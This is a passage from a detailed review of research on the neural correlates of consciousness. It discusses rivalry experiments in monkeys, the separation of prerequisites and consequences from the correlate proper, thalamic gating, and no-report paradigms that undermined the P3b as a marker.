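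Hesse and Tsao recorded from dozens of cells at once, so they could measure the population's response on individual trials without averaging. When the image physically changed, the responses fell into two clear groups, one for faces and one for objects. Surprisingly, most responses during rivalry lay between these groups. This was true even when the researchers pooled all the rivalry trials without sorting them by percept, so wrong guesses about what the monkey saw could not explain it.

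Mixed percepts are another possible explanation, since people sometimes see patches of both images. In simulations, Hesse and Tsao had to assume an even mixture of the two on 50 to 70 per cent of trials to match the recordings. Their human participants all reported seeing no mixture on most trials.

They then tested directly for a trace of the hidden image. The monkeys saw image A in competition with either image B or image C. On trials when A was dominant, they used a decoder to identify from the neurons' activity whether B or C was being suppressed. It was right 74 per cent of the time, when chance was 50 per cent. When B or C was dominant, a decoder using the same cells identified the dominant image correctly 88 per cent of the time.

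Trials on which the monkey really saw B or C could have contributed to the 74 per cent. But to explain the whole result, nearly half of the trials would have had to be misclassified, even if the decoder had been perfect on those trials and at chance on the rest. In the human test, 7 per cent were misclassified. A more serious possibility is that the neurons kept some trace of an image the monkey had recently seen. Each pair appeared in blocks of twelve trials lasting less than ten seconds, so the monkey may often have seen B or C moments before it was suppressed.

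Cells in ML that distinguished B from C strongly when the monkey saw them also tended to do so when the images were suppressed (r = 0.55 across 66 cells). Perceived and suppressed images therefore did not have separate sets of neurons, so an experimenter couldn't solve the problem by looking only at the "conscious" cells.

### Alternating between seen and unseen faces

Hesse and Tsao proposed two ways in which the same neurons could carry both images. The neurons might combine the two, so that each neuron's firing rate was a weighted average. Or they might represent the perceived image with some spikes and the physical stimulus with others, perhaps at different moments. In the second case, activity at certain moments might occur only with the percept, and it could serve as an exclusive marker if researchers could identify those moments.

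In October 2026, Hesse, Tsao and colleagues posted a preprint with evidence of such alternation. *Your Brain May Be Switching Between Two Versions of Reality* (Starr, 2026) describes the design. Two macaques wore glasses with one red and one cyan lens, which let the researchers show a different image to each eye. Using flash suppression, they showed a face to one eye and then added a second face in the other eye. They confirmed with human participants that the second face dominated perception.

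侯 (2026), in the Chinese news report *猴子神经信号揭示：眼不见，不代表脑不知*, adds that the researchers first showed each face alone to learn what pattern of activity it produced in the inferotemporal and prefrontal cortex. When both faces were present, activity switched rapidly between the two patterns. The signals for the perceived and suppressed faces were about equally strong, and the researchers could reconstruct both faces from the neural activity.

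According to The Transmitter's *Cortical activity toggles between seen, unseen images* (2026), the neurons switched from one face to the other roughly every 60 milliseconds. Starr gives a similar rate of about 15 times a second. The percept changes far more slowly. In the 2020 experiment, an image typically stayed dominant for about 7 seconds, long enough for around a hundred switches at this rate.

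Earlier experiments probably missed this because they averaged across trials. Theofanis Panagiotaropoulos, a neuroscientist at the University of Athens quoted by 侯, explains that older techniques recorded one neuron at a time, so researchers had to combine many trials. If a neuron fires 50 times a second for one face and 10 for the other, and switches at different moments on each trial, its average will be about 30 throughout, which would look like a constant blend of the two faces.

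This finding challenges uniqueness more seriously than a faint response to a masked word does. A suppressed face activates the same neurons about as strongly as a perceived one, so the location and strength of the activity don't distinguish the two. The difference may be in how the neurons encode the faces. Starr reports that the neurons were more sharply tuned to the features of the perceived face when they represented it than to those of the suppressed face when they represented that one. A sharply tuned neuron changes its firing more when a feature changes.

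Sharper tuning could therefore be a marker, but flash suppression makes it hard to be sure. The perceived face is also the newer one, and neurons may represent it more sharply because they have had less time to adapt to it. Hesse and Tsao had themselves criticised the method in 2020, because the physical input differs depending on whether an image is perceived or suppressed. In spontaneous rivalry, the older image can return to awareness without any change on the screen, so comparing tuning there would help separate the effects of novelty from those of consciousness.

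*Scientists Find Evidence That the Human Brain Is Constantly Snapping* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the preprint as calling the alternating periods "conscious and suppressed micro-epochs". Nobody has shown that the monkey's experience flickers 15 times a second, though the name could suggest it. If monkeys see what people report, the second face stays visible throughout, even while these neurons represent the first. Their representation of the perceived face would then not be universal, since it would lapse while the monkey still saw that face. Either other neurons would sustain the experience during the gaps, or the experience would depend on activity over more than 60 milliseconds.

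All of this assumes that monkeys see what people report seeing, because the two animals never indicated which face they perceived. Misjudging the percept could not create the rapid switching, but it could lead the researchers to label the wrong pattern as the conscious one. If the monkeys, unlike people, saw both faces flickering or blended together, the activity for the "suppressed" face would not have been unconscious. The researchers also recorded from only a few regions, so other regions may separate the images more cleanly.

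Lucia Melloni, a neuroscientist at Ruhr University Bochum, said the work was careful but did not try to answer the central question, which is why the brain becomes conscious of one image and not the other. Tsao describes it more modestly, as a step toward identifying the neural correlates. Melloni's point is fair, since even a perfect marker of the perceived face would not explain how that face came to be perceived instead of the other image. But the recordings narrow the search by making it harder to defend strong activity in these neurons alone as a candidate.

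### Patients and animals that cannot report

Uniqueness matters most in practice when individuals can't report what they experienced. A marker that occurs only when someone consciously hears a particular sound would also show that a patient is conscious. Its absence would show much less, because to conclude that a patient is unconscious, doctors would need a marker that is present whenever someone is conscious.

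The auditory "global effect" is one attempt at such a test. In *Neural signature of the conscious processing of auditory regularities*, Bekinschtein, Dehaene and colleagues (2009) played sequences of five sounds. When most sequences consist of four identical sounds and a different fifth one, the brain responds to the different sound each time, but listeners also come to expect it. A rare sequence of five identical sounds then breaks the wider pattern, even though no sound in it differs from the others. The global effect is the brain's late, widespread response to this rare sequence.

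Healthy people showed the effect only when they were paying attention and noticed the wider pattern. Among eight patients who could not communicate, it appeared only in those whom doctors considered conscious. A conscious person who is distracted can fail the test, so its value depends on whether the effect occurs only with consciousness.

Tzovara and colleagues (2015), in *Neural detection of complex sound sequences in the absence of consciousness*, argued that this marker can occur without consciousness. They could decode the difference between common and rare sequences from the EEG of 10 of 24 patients in a coma after cardiac arrest, some of whom were sedated and cooled. Naccache and colleagues replied that the patients' brains might have picked up simpler statistical regularities in the sounds, in which case the effect was not the one proposed as a marker of consciousness. As with the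 P3b, the dispute is about which brain responses count as the same event.

Base rates also limit what doctors can conclude from a positive test. If 10 per cent of a group of unresponsive patients are conscious, and a test is positive in 90 per cent of the conscious patients and 10 per cent of the unconscious ones, half of the positive results will be false. *Consciousness in humans and non-human animals* warns that testing one cognitive function, such as attention, may not be enough to establish a patient's level of consciousness, because many functions might work without consciousness. Combining tests helps if they do not all fail in the same patients.

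In animals, researchers first need a way to tell seen from unseen stimuli. *Monkeys experience the visual world the same way people do* (2021), a Yale University news release, describes a non-verbal method that Moshe Shay Ben-Haim and colleagues used with rhesus monkeys. It uses tasks in which people behave in opposite ways depending on whether they notice a cue. If a visible cue always appears on the side opposite where the target will appear, people learn to look away from the cue and respond faster. If the cue is too brief to notice, it draws their attention to the wrong side and slows them down. The monkeys showed the same pattern.

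Ben-Haim concluded that monkeys have both unconscious perception and a human-like visual awareness. The reversal is good evidence of two kinds of processing. The claim that one of them is conscious is an inference from people, which is easier to accept for a monkey than for an animal with a very different brain.

Crows lack the layered cortex that mammals have. In *A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird*, Nieder, Wagener and Rinnert (2020) trained two crows to report whether they had seen a faint visual stimulus. A cue telling them how to respond came only after a delay, so they could not prepare the movement while waiting. At first, the activity of neurons in a high-level area of the crow's brain varied mainly with the strength of the stimulus. Later, it varied with whether the crow would report seeing the stimulus, even when the stimulus was the same.

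This is the crow equivalent of comparing seen and unseen trials in people. The late activity may be a marker of what the bird experienced, or it may reflect an unconscious decision that the bird remembers until the cue arrives. In people, researchers can check a marker against cases such as blindsight, where patients can make correct choices about things they report not seeing. A crow's trained response serves as both its choice and its report, so the experiment cannot show whether the activity would also occur without any experience.

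## Causes and effects of conscious perception that appear in the contrast

A contrast between seen and unseen trials captures both the brain differences that led people to see the stimulus on only some trials and the further processing that seeing it made possible. In *Distilling the neural correlates of consciousness*, Aru, Bachmann and colleagues (2012) therefore divided the result of a contrast into prerequisites, which help cause the experience; the NCC proper, which directly underlies it; and consequences, which the experience causes. De Graaf, Hsieh and Sack made the same division that year. *On the various neural correlates of consciousness* argues that a conventional experiment cannot distinguish the three even in principle, although a research programme that combines several methods might.

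Others had noticed the problem earlier. In 2004, Overgaard named three factors that confound contrastive comparisons: unconscious processes, introspective reports and attention. In the later terminology, attention is usually a prerequisite and reporting is a consequence. Unconscious processing does not clearly belong to either group, because the brain may process seen and unseen stimuli differently in ways that neither cause the experience nor result from it. Aru and Bachmann (2015), in *Beyond the Simple Contrastive Analysis*, also credit Steven Miller, who argued in 2007 that the contrast does not isolate the NCC. Miller's main concern was whether activity that correlates with an experience also constitutes it.

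### Why all three survive the subtraction

In a simple hypothetical case, attention makes a person more likely to see a face, the NCC proper occurs whenever they see it, and seeing it usually leads them to store it in memory. An experimenter shows the person the same faint face 200 times. They see it on 80 of the 100 trials when they are attentive and on 20 of the 100 when they are not. They store it in memory on 90 of the 100 trials when they see it, and on none of the others.

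| Process | Occurs on how many of the 100 seen trials | Occurs on how many of the 100 unseen trials |
|---|---|---|
| Attention (prerequisite) | 80 | 20 |
| NCC proper | 100 | 0 |
| Storage in memory (consequence) | 90 | 0 |

All three processes are more common on seen trials, even though the stimulus never changed. The NCC proper shows the largest difference in this table, but an electrode measures the size of a signal, not how often a process occurs. If attention, the NCC proper and memory storage add 5, 1 and 4 microvolts respectively whenever they occur, the average differences between seen and unseen trials will be 3, 1 and 3.6 microvolts, so the NCC proper will produce the smallest effect.

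Comparing only the attentive trials would remove the difference in attention, but the person still missed 20 faces on those trials, so something else must explain those misses. No single prerequisite has to be necessary or sufficient for conscious perception. In this example, the person sees some faces without attending and misses others despite attending.

The consequences of conscious perception are hard to keep out of the contrast because, as Aru and colleagues point out, most theories, like Baars's, give consciousness some function. Among these consequences, researchers have tried hardest to remove the report itself. According to Stockart and colleagues, researchers have done less to separate the NCC proper from its prerequisites.

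The division could also explain why experiments disagree about when brain activity starts to differ between seen and unseen trials. Some find a difference as soon as the stimulus appears or within about 100 milliseconds, and others find none until after 300 milliseconds. Aru and colleagues suggest that some early differences are prerequisites for conscious perception and some late ones are consequences of it.

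### Attention

Lepauvre and Melloni note that shifts of attention might explain why people see a masked stimulus on some trials and miss it on others. Researchers have not always separated attention from consciousness. Most now agree that the two are different mechanisms, but they still debate what role attention plays in consciousness.

Some prefrontal activity may also be a prerequisite for conscious perception. Aru and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's prefrontal activity, and its coupling with activity in the visual cortex, decreased after they practised identifying stimuli. Contrastive experiments usually make stimuli hard to recognise, so the prefrontal cortex may be helping people make sense of a poor signal, and may contribute less to ordinary vision.

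### The state of the brain before the stimulus

The clearest prerequisites occur before the stimulus, because nobody can experience a stimulus before it appears. Aru and colleagues describe an experiment with transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a magnetic pulse activates neurons through the skull. A pulse over the visual cortex can make people see a flash of light, called a phosphene. The brain's alpha rhythm repeats about ten times a second, and people were 15 per cent more likely to see a phosphene when the pulse arrived at one point in the cycle than at the opposite point, about 50 milliseconds away.

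Rhythms like this can also contaminate the recording after a stimulus appears. Suppose the alpha rhythm tends to be near a peak when people go on to see a face and near a trough when they miss it. If the rhythm continues after the face appears, subtracting unseen from seen trials will leave a wave that the face did not cause. Researchers usually correct for earlier activity by subtracting its average level, but a regular wave averages about zero over a full cycle, so the correction would not remove the wave.

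In binocular rivalry, changes inside the brain must determine which image the person sees. On one long-standing account, neurons that represent the visible image inhibit those that represent the hidden one. The active neurons gradually adapt, which weakens the inhibition until the hidden image becomes visible. Aru and colleagues count the inhibition as a prerequisite, since it helps determine which image becomes conscious but is not part of the neural activity sufficient for seeing it.

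### Expectation

Melloni, Schwiedrzik and colleagues (2011), in *Expectations change the signatures and timing of electrophysiological correlates of perceptual awareness*, studied how knowing what to look for affects conscious perception. According to the Max Planck Society's *Expectations speed up conscious perception*, participants looked at a series of images made of scattered dots, in which a symbol gradually emerged. Once the symbol was clear, they saw the same images in reverse order, so that it faded. After each image, they indicated whether they could see the symbol. As it faded, they could still see it in images that had been too noisy for them when it was emerging.

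The EEG difference between seen and unseen symbols appeared at about 300 milliseconds when people had no expectations and at about 200 milliseconds when they did. Wolf Singer, one of the researchers, thought that earlier EEG studies might have linked the wrong activity to consciousness because they relied heavily on the order of events.

In their review, Aru and colleagues used the same experiment to sort brain activity into the three kinds. A difference at about 100 milliseconds appeared only when people had no expectations, so the reviewers took it to be a prerequisite. A late difference, the P3, appeared when people had to put the symbol into working memory, which holds information for immediate use, but not when they already had the symbol in mind. This suggested that the P3 was a consequence of conscious perception. A component at about 200 milliseconds was left as the best candidate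 for the NCC proper.

This sorting is open to doubt. Reversing the order of the images changed people's expectations and also meant they already had the symbol in memory, so it is hard to tell which change removed which difference. People may also have kept answering "seen" partly because they had just seen the symbol clearly. If the activity underlying the experience can move from about 300 to about 200 milliseconds, an experimenter who looks for it at a fixed time may miss it, a difficulty that Aru and colleagues acknowledge.

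### Raising visibility by two routes

Aru and colleagues propose separating prerequisites from the NCC proper by making the same stimuli easier to see in two different ways. For example, an experimenter could direct people's attention to the stimulus in one condition and tell them what to expect in another. The experimenter would then compare seen with unseen trials in each condition and keep only the differences that appear in both.

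Attention and expectation are useful to compare because attention tends to strengthen responses in sensory areas, while expectation tends to weaken them. If a response increases with attention and decreases with expectation, even though people see the stimulus equally well in both cases, it is unlikely to be the NCC proper.

The test assumes that different routes to seeing have different prerequisites but lead to the same NCC proper. If so, the results should look like this:

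| Process | Differs when attention raises visibility | Differs when expectation raises visibility | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prerequisite for the attention route only | Yes | No | Rejected |
| Prerequisite for both routes | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| NCC proper | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Consequence of seeing | Yes | Yes | Kept |

The test removes only the prerequisites specific to one route. It doesn't remove consequences, because people can remember a face however they came to see it. To remove the consequences, experimenters need a separate comparison, such as one between stimuli that people have to memorize and stimuli already in their memory.

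The test could also reject a genuine correlate. In the toy case of seeing red, attention might work through region D, and expectation through regions A and B together. Neither set of activity would then appear in both comparisons, although each would be sufficient for the experience.

### Familiar pictures in the visual cortex

Aru, Axmacher and colleagues (2012) tried a version of this test on gamma activity recorded inside the brain. Earlier recordings from 11 patients had made this activity a strong candidate for a neural correlate of consciousness. When the patients recognised a masked picture, gamma activity in their higher visual areas rose sharply, starting about 150 milliseconds after the picture appeared.

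Aru and colleagues recorded brain activity from six epilepsy patients with electrodes over the occipital and temporal lobes. At the start of each block of trials, the patients memorised clear photographs of people against various backgrounds. They then saw these photographs and some new ones for 150 milliseconds each, with random visual noise added at one of two levels. One second later, they judged whether the person was male or female and said whether they had seen a person.

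Patients reported seeing a person more often when there was less noise, and also when they had already seen the clear photograph. The two effects were similar in size. With only six patients, this is weak evidence that the effects were equal, but another eight people who rated visibility on an 11-point scale also showed effects of similar size.

Seven recording channels, in five of the patients, responded more strongly to pictures with a person than to backgrounds alone. Their high-gamma activity, at 70 to 150 cycles per second, gave these results:

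| Comparison | Channels with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Seen versus unseen, at the same noise level | 5 of 7 |
| Less noise versus more noise | 6 of 7 |
| Familiar versus new picture | 0 of 7 |

An ordinary contrast would have included only the comparison in the top row, which yields five channels as candidate neural correlates of consciousness. Because prior exposure affected what people reported but not the gamma activity, Aru and colleagues concluded that this activity reflects the sensory evidence and not conscious perception.

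They calculated that they had at least a 90 per cent chance, on average, of detecting a 30 per cent change in activity. But an effect of seeing might have produced a much smaller change. Suppose a channel's activity is 1 on unseen trials and 1.5 on seen trials, and prior exposure raises the proportion of seen trials from 50 to 70 per cent. The average activity would rise from 1.25 to 1.35, an increase of only 8 per cent. Still, reducing the noise had a similar effect to prior exposure on reports and clearly changed the activity, so the channels seem to respond to sensory evidence beyond any effect of seeing. They might respond to both.

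The brain could also have responded more weakly to a familiar picture because it had processed that picture before, and this reduction might have cancelled out an increase due to consciously seeing it. Aru and colleagues reply that repeating a degraded picture usually strengthens the response. This does not fully rule out the possibility, because their patients saw a clear picture first and a degraded one only later.

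Stockart and colleagues raise the more basic objection that prior exposure may have changed what patients reported without changing what they experienced, in which case gamma activity could still be part of the NCC proper. Aru and colleagues had anticipated this and asked patients specifically whether they perceived a person. Patients rarely said yes to pictures that contained only a background, averaging 1.5 false alarms in 44 trials.

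However, those control pictures were all new. A patient who recognised the background of a familiar photograph might have remembered that it included a person and so answered "seen". To test this, experimenters could show a clear photograph of a person and later show the same background, under noise, with the person removed. If patients often reported seeing someone, memory would be influencing their reports, but the test wouldn't show whether they had vividly imagined the person or only inferred that someone was there.

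Stockart and colleagues describe a study of five patients in which continuous flash suppression helped to hide faces. High-gamma activity in the fusiform gyrus matched the patients' visibility ratings better than it matched stimulus strength. This is evidence that such activity is closely related to seeing faces, but it does not show whether the activity belongs to the NCC proper, because a shared prerequisite would also follow visibility closely.

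*Neuronal integration in visual cortex elevates face category tuning* (2012) suggests that the part of the response that identifies a face is not enough for seeing it. Visible and invisible faces produced similar patterns in the visual cortex, and a decoder trained on one kind could detect the other. Only visible faces strongly enhanced the response and increased connectivity between higher and lower visual areas.

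After rejecting local gamma activity, Aru and colleagues still considered communication between distant areas a viable candidate, but they had too few electrodes to test it. Three years later, Aru and Bachmann were less optimistic. They cited work suggesting that the state of large-scale networks before a stimulus affects whether people see the stimulus, so long-distance communication could be a prerequisite too.

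### What timing can show

Timing can distinguish the prerequisites and consequences of conscious perception from its correlates only at the extremes. A difference in brain activity before the stimulus is a prerequisite, and one that appears two seconds after a 30-millisecond flash is probably a consequence. But most proposed correlates occur within the first half-second. If the medial temporal neurons that respond at about 300 milliseconds are storing memories, as Aru and colleagues believe, consequences have already begun by then.

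Researchers also do not know exactly when an experience starts. Suppose one difference appears at 200 milliseconds and another at 400. If the experience starts at 200, the earlier activity could underlie it and the later activity could be an effect. If it starts at 400, the earlier activity is a prerequisite. The recordings would look the same in both cases. Calling the earlier activity a prerequisite based on timing alone assumes that the experience starts later, which a recurrent processing theorist would dispute.

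Aru and colleagues find some support for their own ordering in experiments that interrupt binocular rivalry with blank screens, which lets researchers time brain responses from the moment the images return. Pitts and Britz reviewed these experiments and identified three stages:

- **130 to 160 milliseconds:** activity varies with what the person goes on to see, but the brain has not yet formed a stable representation of the image.
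- **200 to 300 milliseconds:** a negative response appears once the representation is stable. Pitts and Britz considered this the main candidate for a correlate of awareness.
- **400 to 600 milliseconds:** a positive response may reflect further processing or working memory.

Pitts and Britz had another reason besides timing to treat the earliest activity as preconscious, but it depends on the assumption that people cannot experience an image until the brain represents it stably.

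Prerequisites and the NCC proper may also overlap in time. Attention might only need to start the process, or it might have to continue for as long as the person sees the face. If it only starts the process, experimenters could show the face for longer and analyse the later part of the recording. Aru and colleagues thought too little was known about how long prerequisites last to rely on this approach. Masking adds another overlap, because the brain may be storing the target in memory while the person is already experiencing the mask.

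Even a long lead can be difficult to interpret. Stockart and colleagues describe a study of binocular rivalry in which researchers used recordings from the lateral occipital cortex to decode the image a patient was about to report, up to 1.5 seconds before the report. In another study, neurons in two frontal areas predicted switches between the images earlier than neurons in the medial temporal lobe. Stockart and colleagues suggest that the frontal areas may help resolve the conflict between the two images, which would make their activity a prerequisite. However, people may not report a switch until the old image has completely disappeared. Part of the apparent lead could then come from activity that occurred while they were already seeing some of the new image.

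### The thalamus and the prefrontal cortex

The thalamus, deep in the brain, passes sensory signals to the cortex and receives signals back. In *Human high-order thalamic nuclei gate conscious perception through the thalamofrontal loop*, Fang, Dang and colleagues (2025) recorded from the thalamus and the prefrontal cortex at the same time. According to Stockart and colleagues, five patients looked for faint striped patterns and could not prepare their answers until after a delay.

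The researchers found that activity differed between seen and unseen patterns in every part of the thalamus they recorded from, as early as 200 milliseconds after the pattern appeared. The differences were earlier and stronger in the intralaminar and medial nuclei, groups of neurons in the inner part of the thalamus, than in the ventral nuclei. Statistical analyses suggested that signals travelled from these inner nuclei to the lateral prefrontal cortex rather than the reverse. The researchers concluded that these inner nuclei act as a gate to conscious perception. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), who include members of the same team, call them the true "gatekeepers" in a letter titled *Neural mechanism of conscious perception for potential clinical applications*.

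If the nuclei are literally a gate, they are a prerequisite. They would help determine which signals become conscious, while the experience itself would depend on what happens afterwards, perhaps in the cortex. Griffiths, Zaehle and colleagues provide some support for this in *Rhythmic interactions between the mediodorsal thalamus and prefrontal cortex precede human visual*. They found that rhythmic interactions between one of the medial nuclei and the prefrontal cortex came before perception in a visual detection task.

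The same recordings are compatible with an NCC proper in the thalamus. Workspace theorists think loops between the thalamus and the cortex help broadcast conscious information, so activity in the thalamus might have to continue throughout the experience. Some of the team's remarks also suggest that the thalamus is more than a gate. According to The Psychologist, the researchers think input from the cortex makes human experience richer, which implies that a simpler kind of experience might be possible with less of this input.

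The direction of the signals does not show which region contains the NCC proper. Signals would travel from the thalamus to the prefrontal cortex if the thalamus were a prerequisite and the prefrontal cortex contained the NCC proper, but also if the thalamus contained the NCC proper and the prefrontal activity were a consequence.

Both could also reflect attention. Liad Mudrik, a neuroscientist quoted by Scientific American (2025), praised the study as one of the most extensive on the thalamus and consciousness, but questioned whether it had captured conscious experience or only attention to a stimulus that people might not have consciously perceived. The delay before answering helps to exclude movement preparation, but not attention or an early decision.

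Other studies have similar limits. *Subcortical correlates of consciousness with human single neuron recordings* reports that individual neurons in the thalamus responded differently to touches that people detected and touches they missed. These participants also had to wait before answering, and they answered aloud so that activity related to moving the arm would not interfere. Kronemer, Aksen and colleagues (2022) found that the networks involved in visual consciousness did not depend on the task of reporting (*Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks*). Report is therefore less likely to explain thalamic activity in general, but attention still could.

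To apply the two-route test, experimenters could make the striped patterns easier to see either by raising their contrast or by directing attention to where they will appear. If the thalamic response increased with attention but not with contrast, even though both made the patterns equally visible, it would probably be a prerequisite related to attention. If the response increased with visibility in both conditions, directed attention alone would not explain it well, but it could still be either a prerequisite that both routes share or a consequence of seeing the patterns.

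## Experiments that remove the report

People who have to report a stimulus do more than see it. Cohen, Dembski and colleagues (2024), in *Neural signatures of visual awareness independent of postperceptual processing*, point out that people are likely to hold a seen stimulus in memory, categorise it and judge it with more confidence, which they cannot do with a stimulus they missed. In a no-report paradigm, experimenters compare seen and unseen stimuli on trials where participants don't have to respond to them. They usually also run the same comparison with reports.

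Suppose that at one electrode, seeing a face adds 2 microvolts and preparing to report it adds 4. The difference between seen and unseen faces will be 6 microvolts with a report and 2 without. If seeing adds nothing at another electrode but preparing to report adds 4, the difference there will fall from 4 to zero. When a difference vanishes like this, researchers usually conclude that it came from the reporting or the thinking that goes with it.

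The experiment tests the minimality requirement in the definition of an NCC. If people have the same experience with and without some piece of activity, and the other relevant brain activity stays the same, then that other activity is sufficient and the piece is superfluous. But if the other activity changes too, the experience might have two correlates, one for each situation, just as the person in the toy case can see red in two ways. That possibility does little to support the view that a single late process accompanies every conscious perception.

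### Inferring what people see

Experimenters who give up the report need some other way to sort the trials. Stockart and colleagues describe three.

One design relies on inattentional blindness, as in the experiment with words in the background. The experimenter waits until after the first phase to ask whether people noticed anything, so the question cannot affect the recordings from that phase. In the second phase, people see the stimuli but still have no reason to report them.

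Eye movements and pupil size can replace a report during binocular rivalry. When people watch a moving pattern, their eyes drift along with it and then jump back, a reflex called optokinetic nystagmus. If one eye is shown stripes moving left and the other stripes moving right, the direction of the drift shows which stripes the person sees. Pupils also shrink when the brighter of two competing images becomes visible. Hesse and Tsao similarly inferred what monkeys saw by tracking their eyes as they followed jumping spots.

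Experimenters can also vary the strength of a stimulus around the threshold and assume that people see the stronger version more often. The physical stimulus then differs between the conditions, so Stockart and colleagues warn against interpreting such a comparison on its own. The comparison becomes informative when paired with a report condition in which the strength stayed constant and only perception varied.

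### Rivalry without button presses

Frässle, Sommer and colleagues (2014), in *Binocular Rivalry*, showed each eye a different image while people lay in an fMRI scanner, and tracked which image they perceived through optokinetic nystagmus and pupil size. When people also pressed buttons to report what they saw, the eye measures matched their reports, and activity in occipital, parietal and frontal areas accompanied switches between the images. When people simply watched, this switch-related activity remained in occipital and parietal areas but disappeared in frontal areas. Frässle and colleagues concluded that frontal activity in rivalry relates to introspection and action, not to the change in perception.

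Recordings from monkeys produced a different result. In *Decoding internally generated transitions of conscious contents in the prefrontal cortex without subjective reports*, Kapoor, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2022) placed electrode arrays in the prefrontal cortex of two macaques. The monkeys watched competing patterns that moved in opposite directions. They had no task, and the researchers inferred from their eye movements which pattern they saw. The researchers could decode the direction the monkeys saw from the activity of groups of prefrontal neurons alone.

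The two results need not conflict. A scanner can miss opposite changes in neighbouring neurons, such as those that prefer upward and downward motion, while electrodes next to the cells would detect them. Hatamimajoumerd and colleagues (2022) found a similar discrepancy within a single fMRI experiment on masked pictures. When people did not report the pictures, the overall frontal response to visible ones disappeared, but the researchers could still decode from the pattern of frontal activity whether a picture had been visible.

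### The end of the P3b as a marker

Pitts, Metzler and Hillyard (2014), in *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception*, used masking to vary people's awareness of a stimulus independently of its relevance to their task. Stimuli that people saw but that were irrelevant to the task produced a negative response over the back of the head at about 200 to 240 milliseconds. Seen stimuli that were relevant produced the same response, followed by a strong P3b at about 380 to 480 milliseconds. Pitts and colleagues could not tell whether the earlier response reflected awareness itself or attention to an object.

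In 2020, Cohen and other colleagues showed people pictures of animals and objects, using masks to control whether the pictures were visible. Visible pictures produced a clear P3b on the half of trials where people reported what they saw, but there was no P3b on the half where they made no report.

Cohen and colleagues (2024) combined this approach with the masking method of Del Cul and colleagues, who had used digits and found that only the P3 followed the sharp rise in visibility as the mask came later. Cohen's team showed each face for about 8 milliseconds, adjusted its contrast for each person, and started a mask 17, 33, 50, 67 or 83 milliseconds after the face appeared. Participants almost never saw the faces at the two shortest intervals, saw about half at 50 milliseconds and almost always saw them at the two longest.

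All 25 participants in the final analysis completed both conditions. In one, they said after every trial whether they had seen a face. In the other, they pressed a button whenever they saw a green ring, which appeared on 15 per cent of trials in the same place as the faces. This task kept them looking where and when the faces appeared, without having to make a decision about them. The researchers excluded trials with rings from the analysis.

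A signal that follows awareness should stay flat between intervals of 17 and 33 milliseconds, because people see nothing at either, then rise sharply around 50 and level off. A signal that follows the strength of the stimulus should keep growing with the interval, as an early visual response at 100 to 140 milliseconds after the stimulus roughly did. The P3b was present with reports and absent without them, as was a pattern of sustained late activity that workspace theorists had also linked to consciousness. Without reports, only one of the main responses changed with the interval as a signal of awareness should. It was a negative wave at about 250 to 300 milliseconds over the front and middle of the head, which Cohen and colleagues call the N2.

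Cohen and colleagues chose the times and electrodes for the N2 using data from 15 other people and preregistered them, so they did not pick the signal to fit their results. The N2's location on the scalp is only weak evidence of where in the brain it originates.

Dembski, Koch and Pitts (2021), in *Perceptual awareness negativity*, count more than a dozen experiments in which people consciously perceived a stimulus without producing a P3b. They also cite oddball experiments, in which only the rare stimulus produces a P3b, although people presumably see or hear the common one just as well. The P3b is also a poor test of consciousness in patients. In one study, 10 of 11 patients in a minimally conscious state showed no P3b.

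Dembski and colleagues conclude that the P3b cannot be a neural correlate of consciousness. They suggest that it might still be sufficient for consciousness without being minimally sufficient, but they gloss "minimally sufficient" as "necessary", which is a different requirement. Their evidence is still enough to reject workspace theorists' use of the P3b as a marker that accompanies all conscious perception. There is also evidence of a P3b to stimuli that people did not see, which leaves little reason to defend it as either necessary or sufficient for consciousness.

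### All-or-none hearing

Workspace theorists could give up the P3b and keep the idea behind it, that conscious perception involves a sudden jump to a different state. Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021), in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, looked for such a jump in people who did not have to report anything.

Average activity cannot show a jump. An average that rises steeply around the threshold could come from a mixture of high and low trials, or from responses that all increase together. The two possibilities differ in how much the activity varies from trial to trial. If the response is either high or low, with a gap d between the two levels, and high on a proportion p of trials, then the standard deviation is

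SD = √(σ² + p(1 − p)d²)

where σ is the ordinary noise around each level. The table gives the values for an invented signal with a gap of 10 units and noise of 2.

| Trials with high activity | Average | SD if all-or-none | SD if gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 50 per cent | 5.0 | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| 95 per cent | 9.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The averages are the same in both cases, but only all-or-none activity becomes more variable in the middle.

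Sergent and colleagues played spoken vowels in continuous noise to 20 people, at several levels around the threshold of hearing. In an active session, people identified each vowel and rated how audible it was. Every participant's ratings varied most near the threshold. Up to about 200 milliseconds, the variability of brain activity stayed flat or grew slightly as the vowels got louder. After about 250 milliseconds, it peaked near the threshold, as the ratings' variability did.

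In a passive session, the same people heard the same sounds while doing unrelated tasks. The late activity again appeared on only some of the trials with an identical sound, starting at about 250 to 300 milliseconds. It seemed to come from the same networks as in the active session, except for some frontal areas involved in executive control.

The researchers also interrupted people at random moments in the passive sessions and asked what was on their minds. The late activity helped predict their answers. Few no-report experiments check what people were experiencing, so this one is more convincing than most.

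The jump could still reflect attention. In the passive session, a vowel had to compete for attention with whatever else the person was doing, and it may have drawn attention on some trials and not on others, which would also produce two levels of activity. Part of the late activity could be a prerequisite for hearing the vowel, if attention let the person hear it, or a consequence, if hearing the vowel drew attention to it.

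The result changed workspace theory. In *New evidence and challenges in ERP and MEG correlates of consciousness*, Filimonov, Koivisto and Revonsuo (2026) describe a newer version, called the "global playground", in which conscious perception can occur without a late positive wave. It still requires activity at about the same time, but this may show up only as a split between trials with high activity and trials with low activity.

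### What became of the visual awareness negativity

Once the P3b was no longer a candidate, the visual awareness negativity became the leading one in scalp recordings. Dembski and colleagues argue that it belongs to the same family as similar negativities in hearing and touch, all of which begin about 120 to 200 milliseconds after a stimulus and come from the sensory cortex for that sense. They knew of six experiments that had failed to find the visual negativity. Five of these had shown stimuli on one side of the screen and then combined the recordings from both sides of the head, which can hide a response that occurs mainly on one side.

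Filimonov and colleagues reviewed 53 studies published from 2020 onward, 49 of which reported a visual awareness negativity. Most of the evidence also suggests that this response does not depend on whether the stimulus is relevant to the task. However, only seven of the studies used a no-report paradigm, so the review provides stronger evidence about how reliably the response accompanies reports of seeing than about what happens without them.

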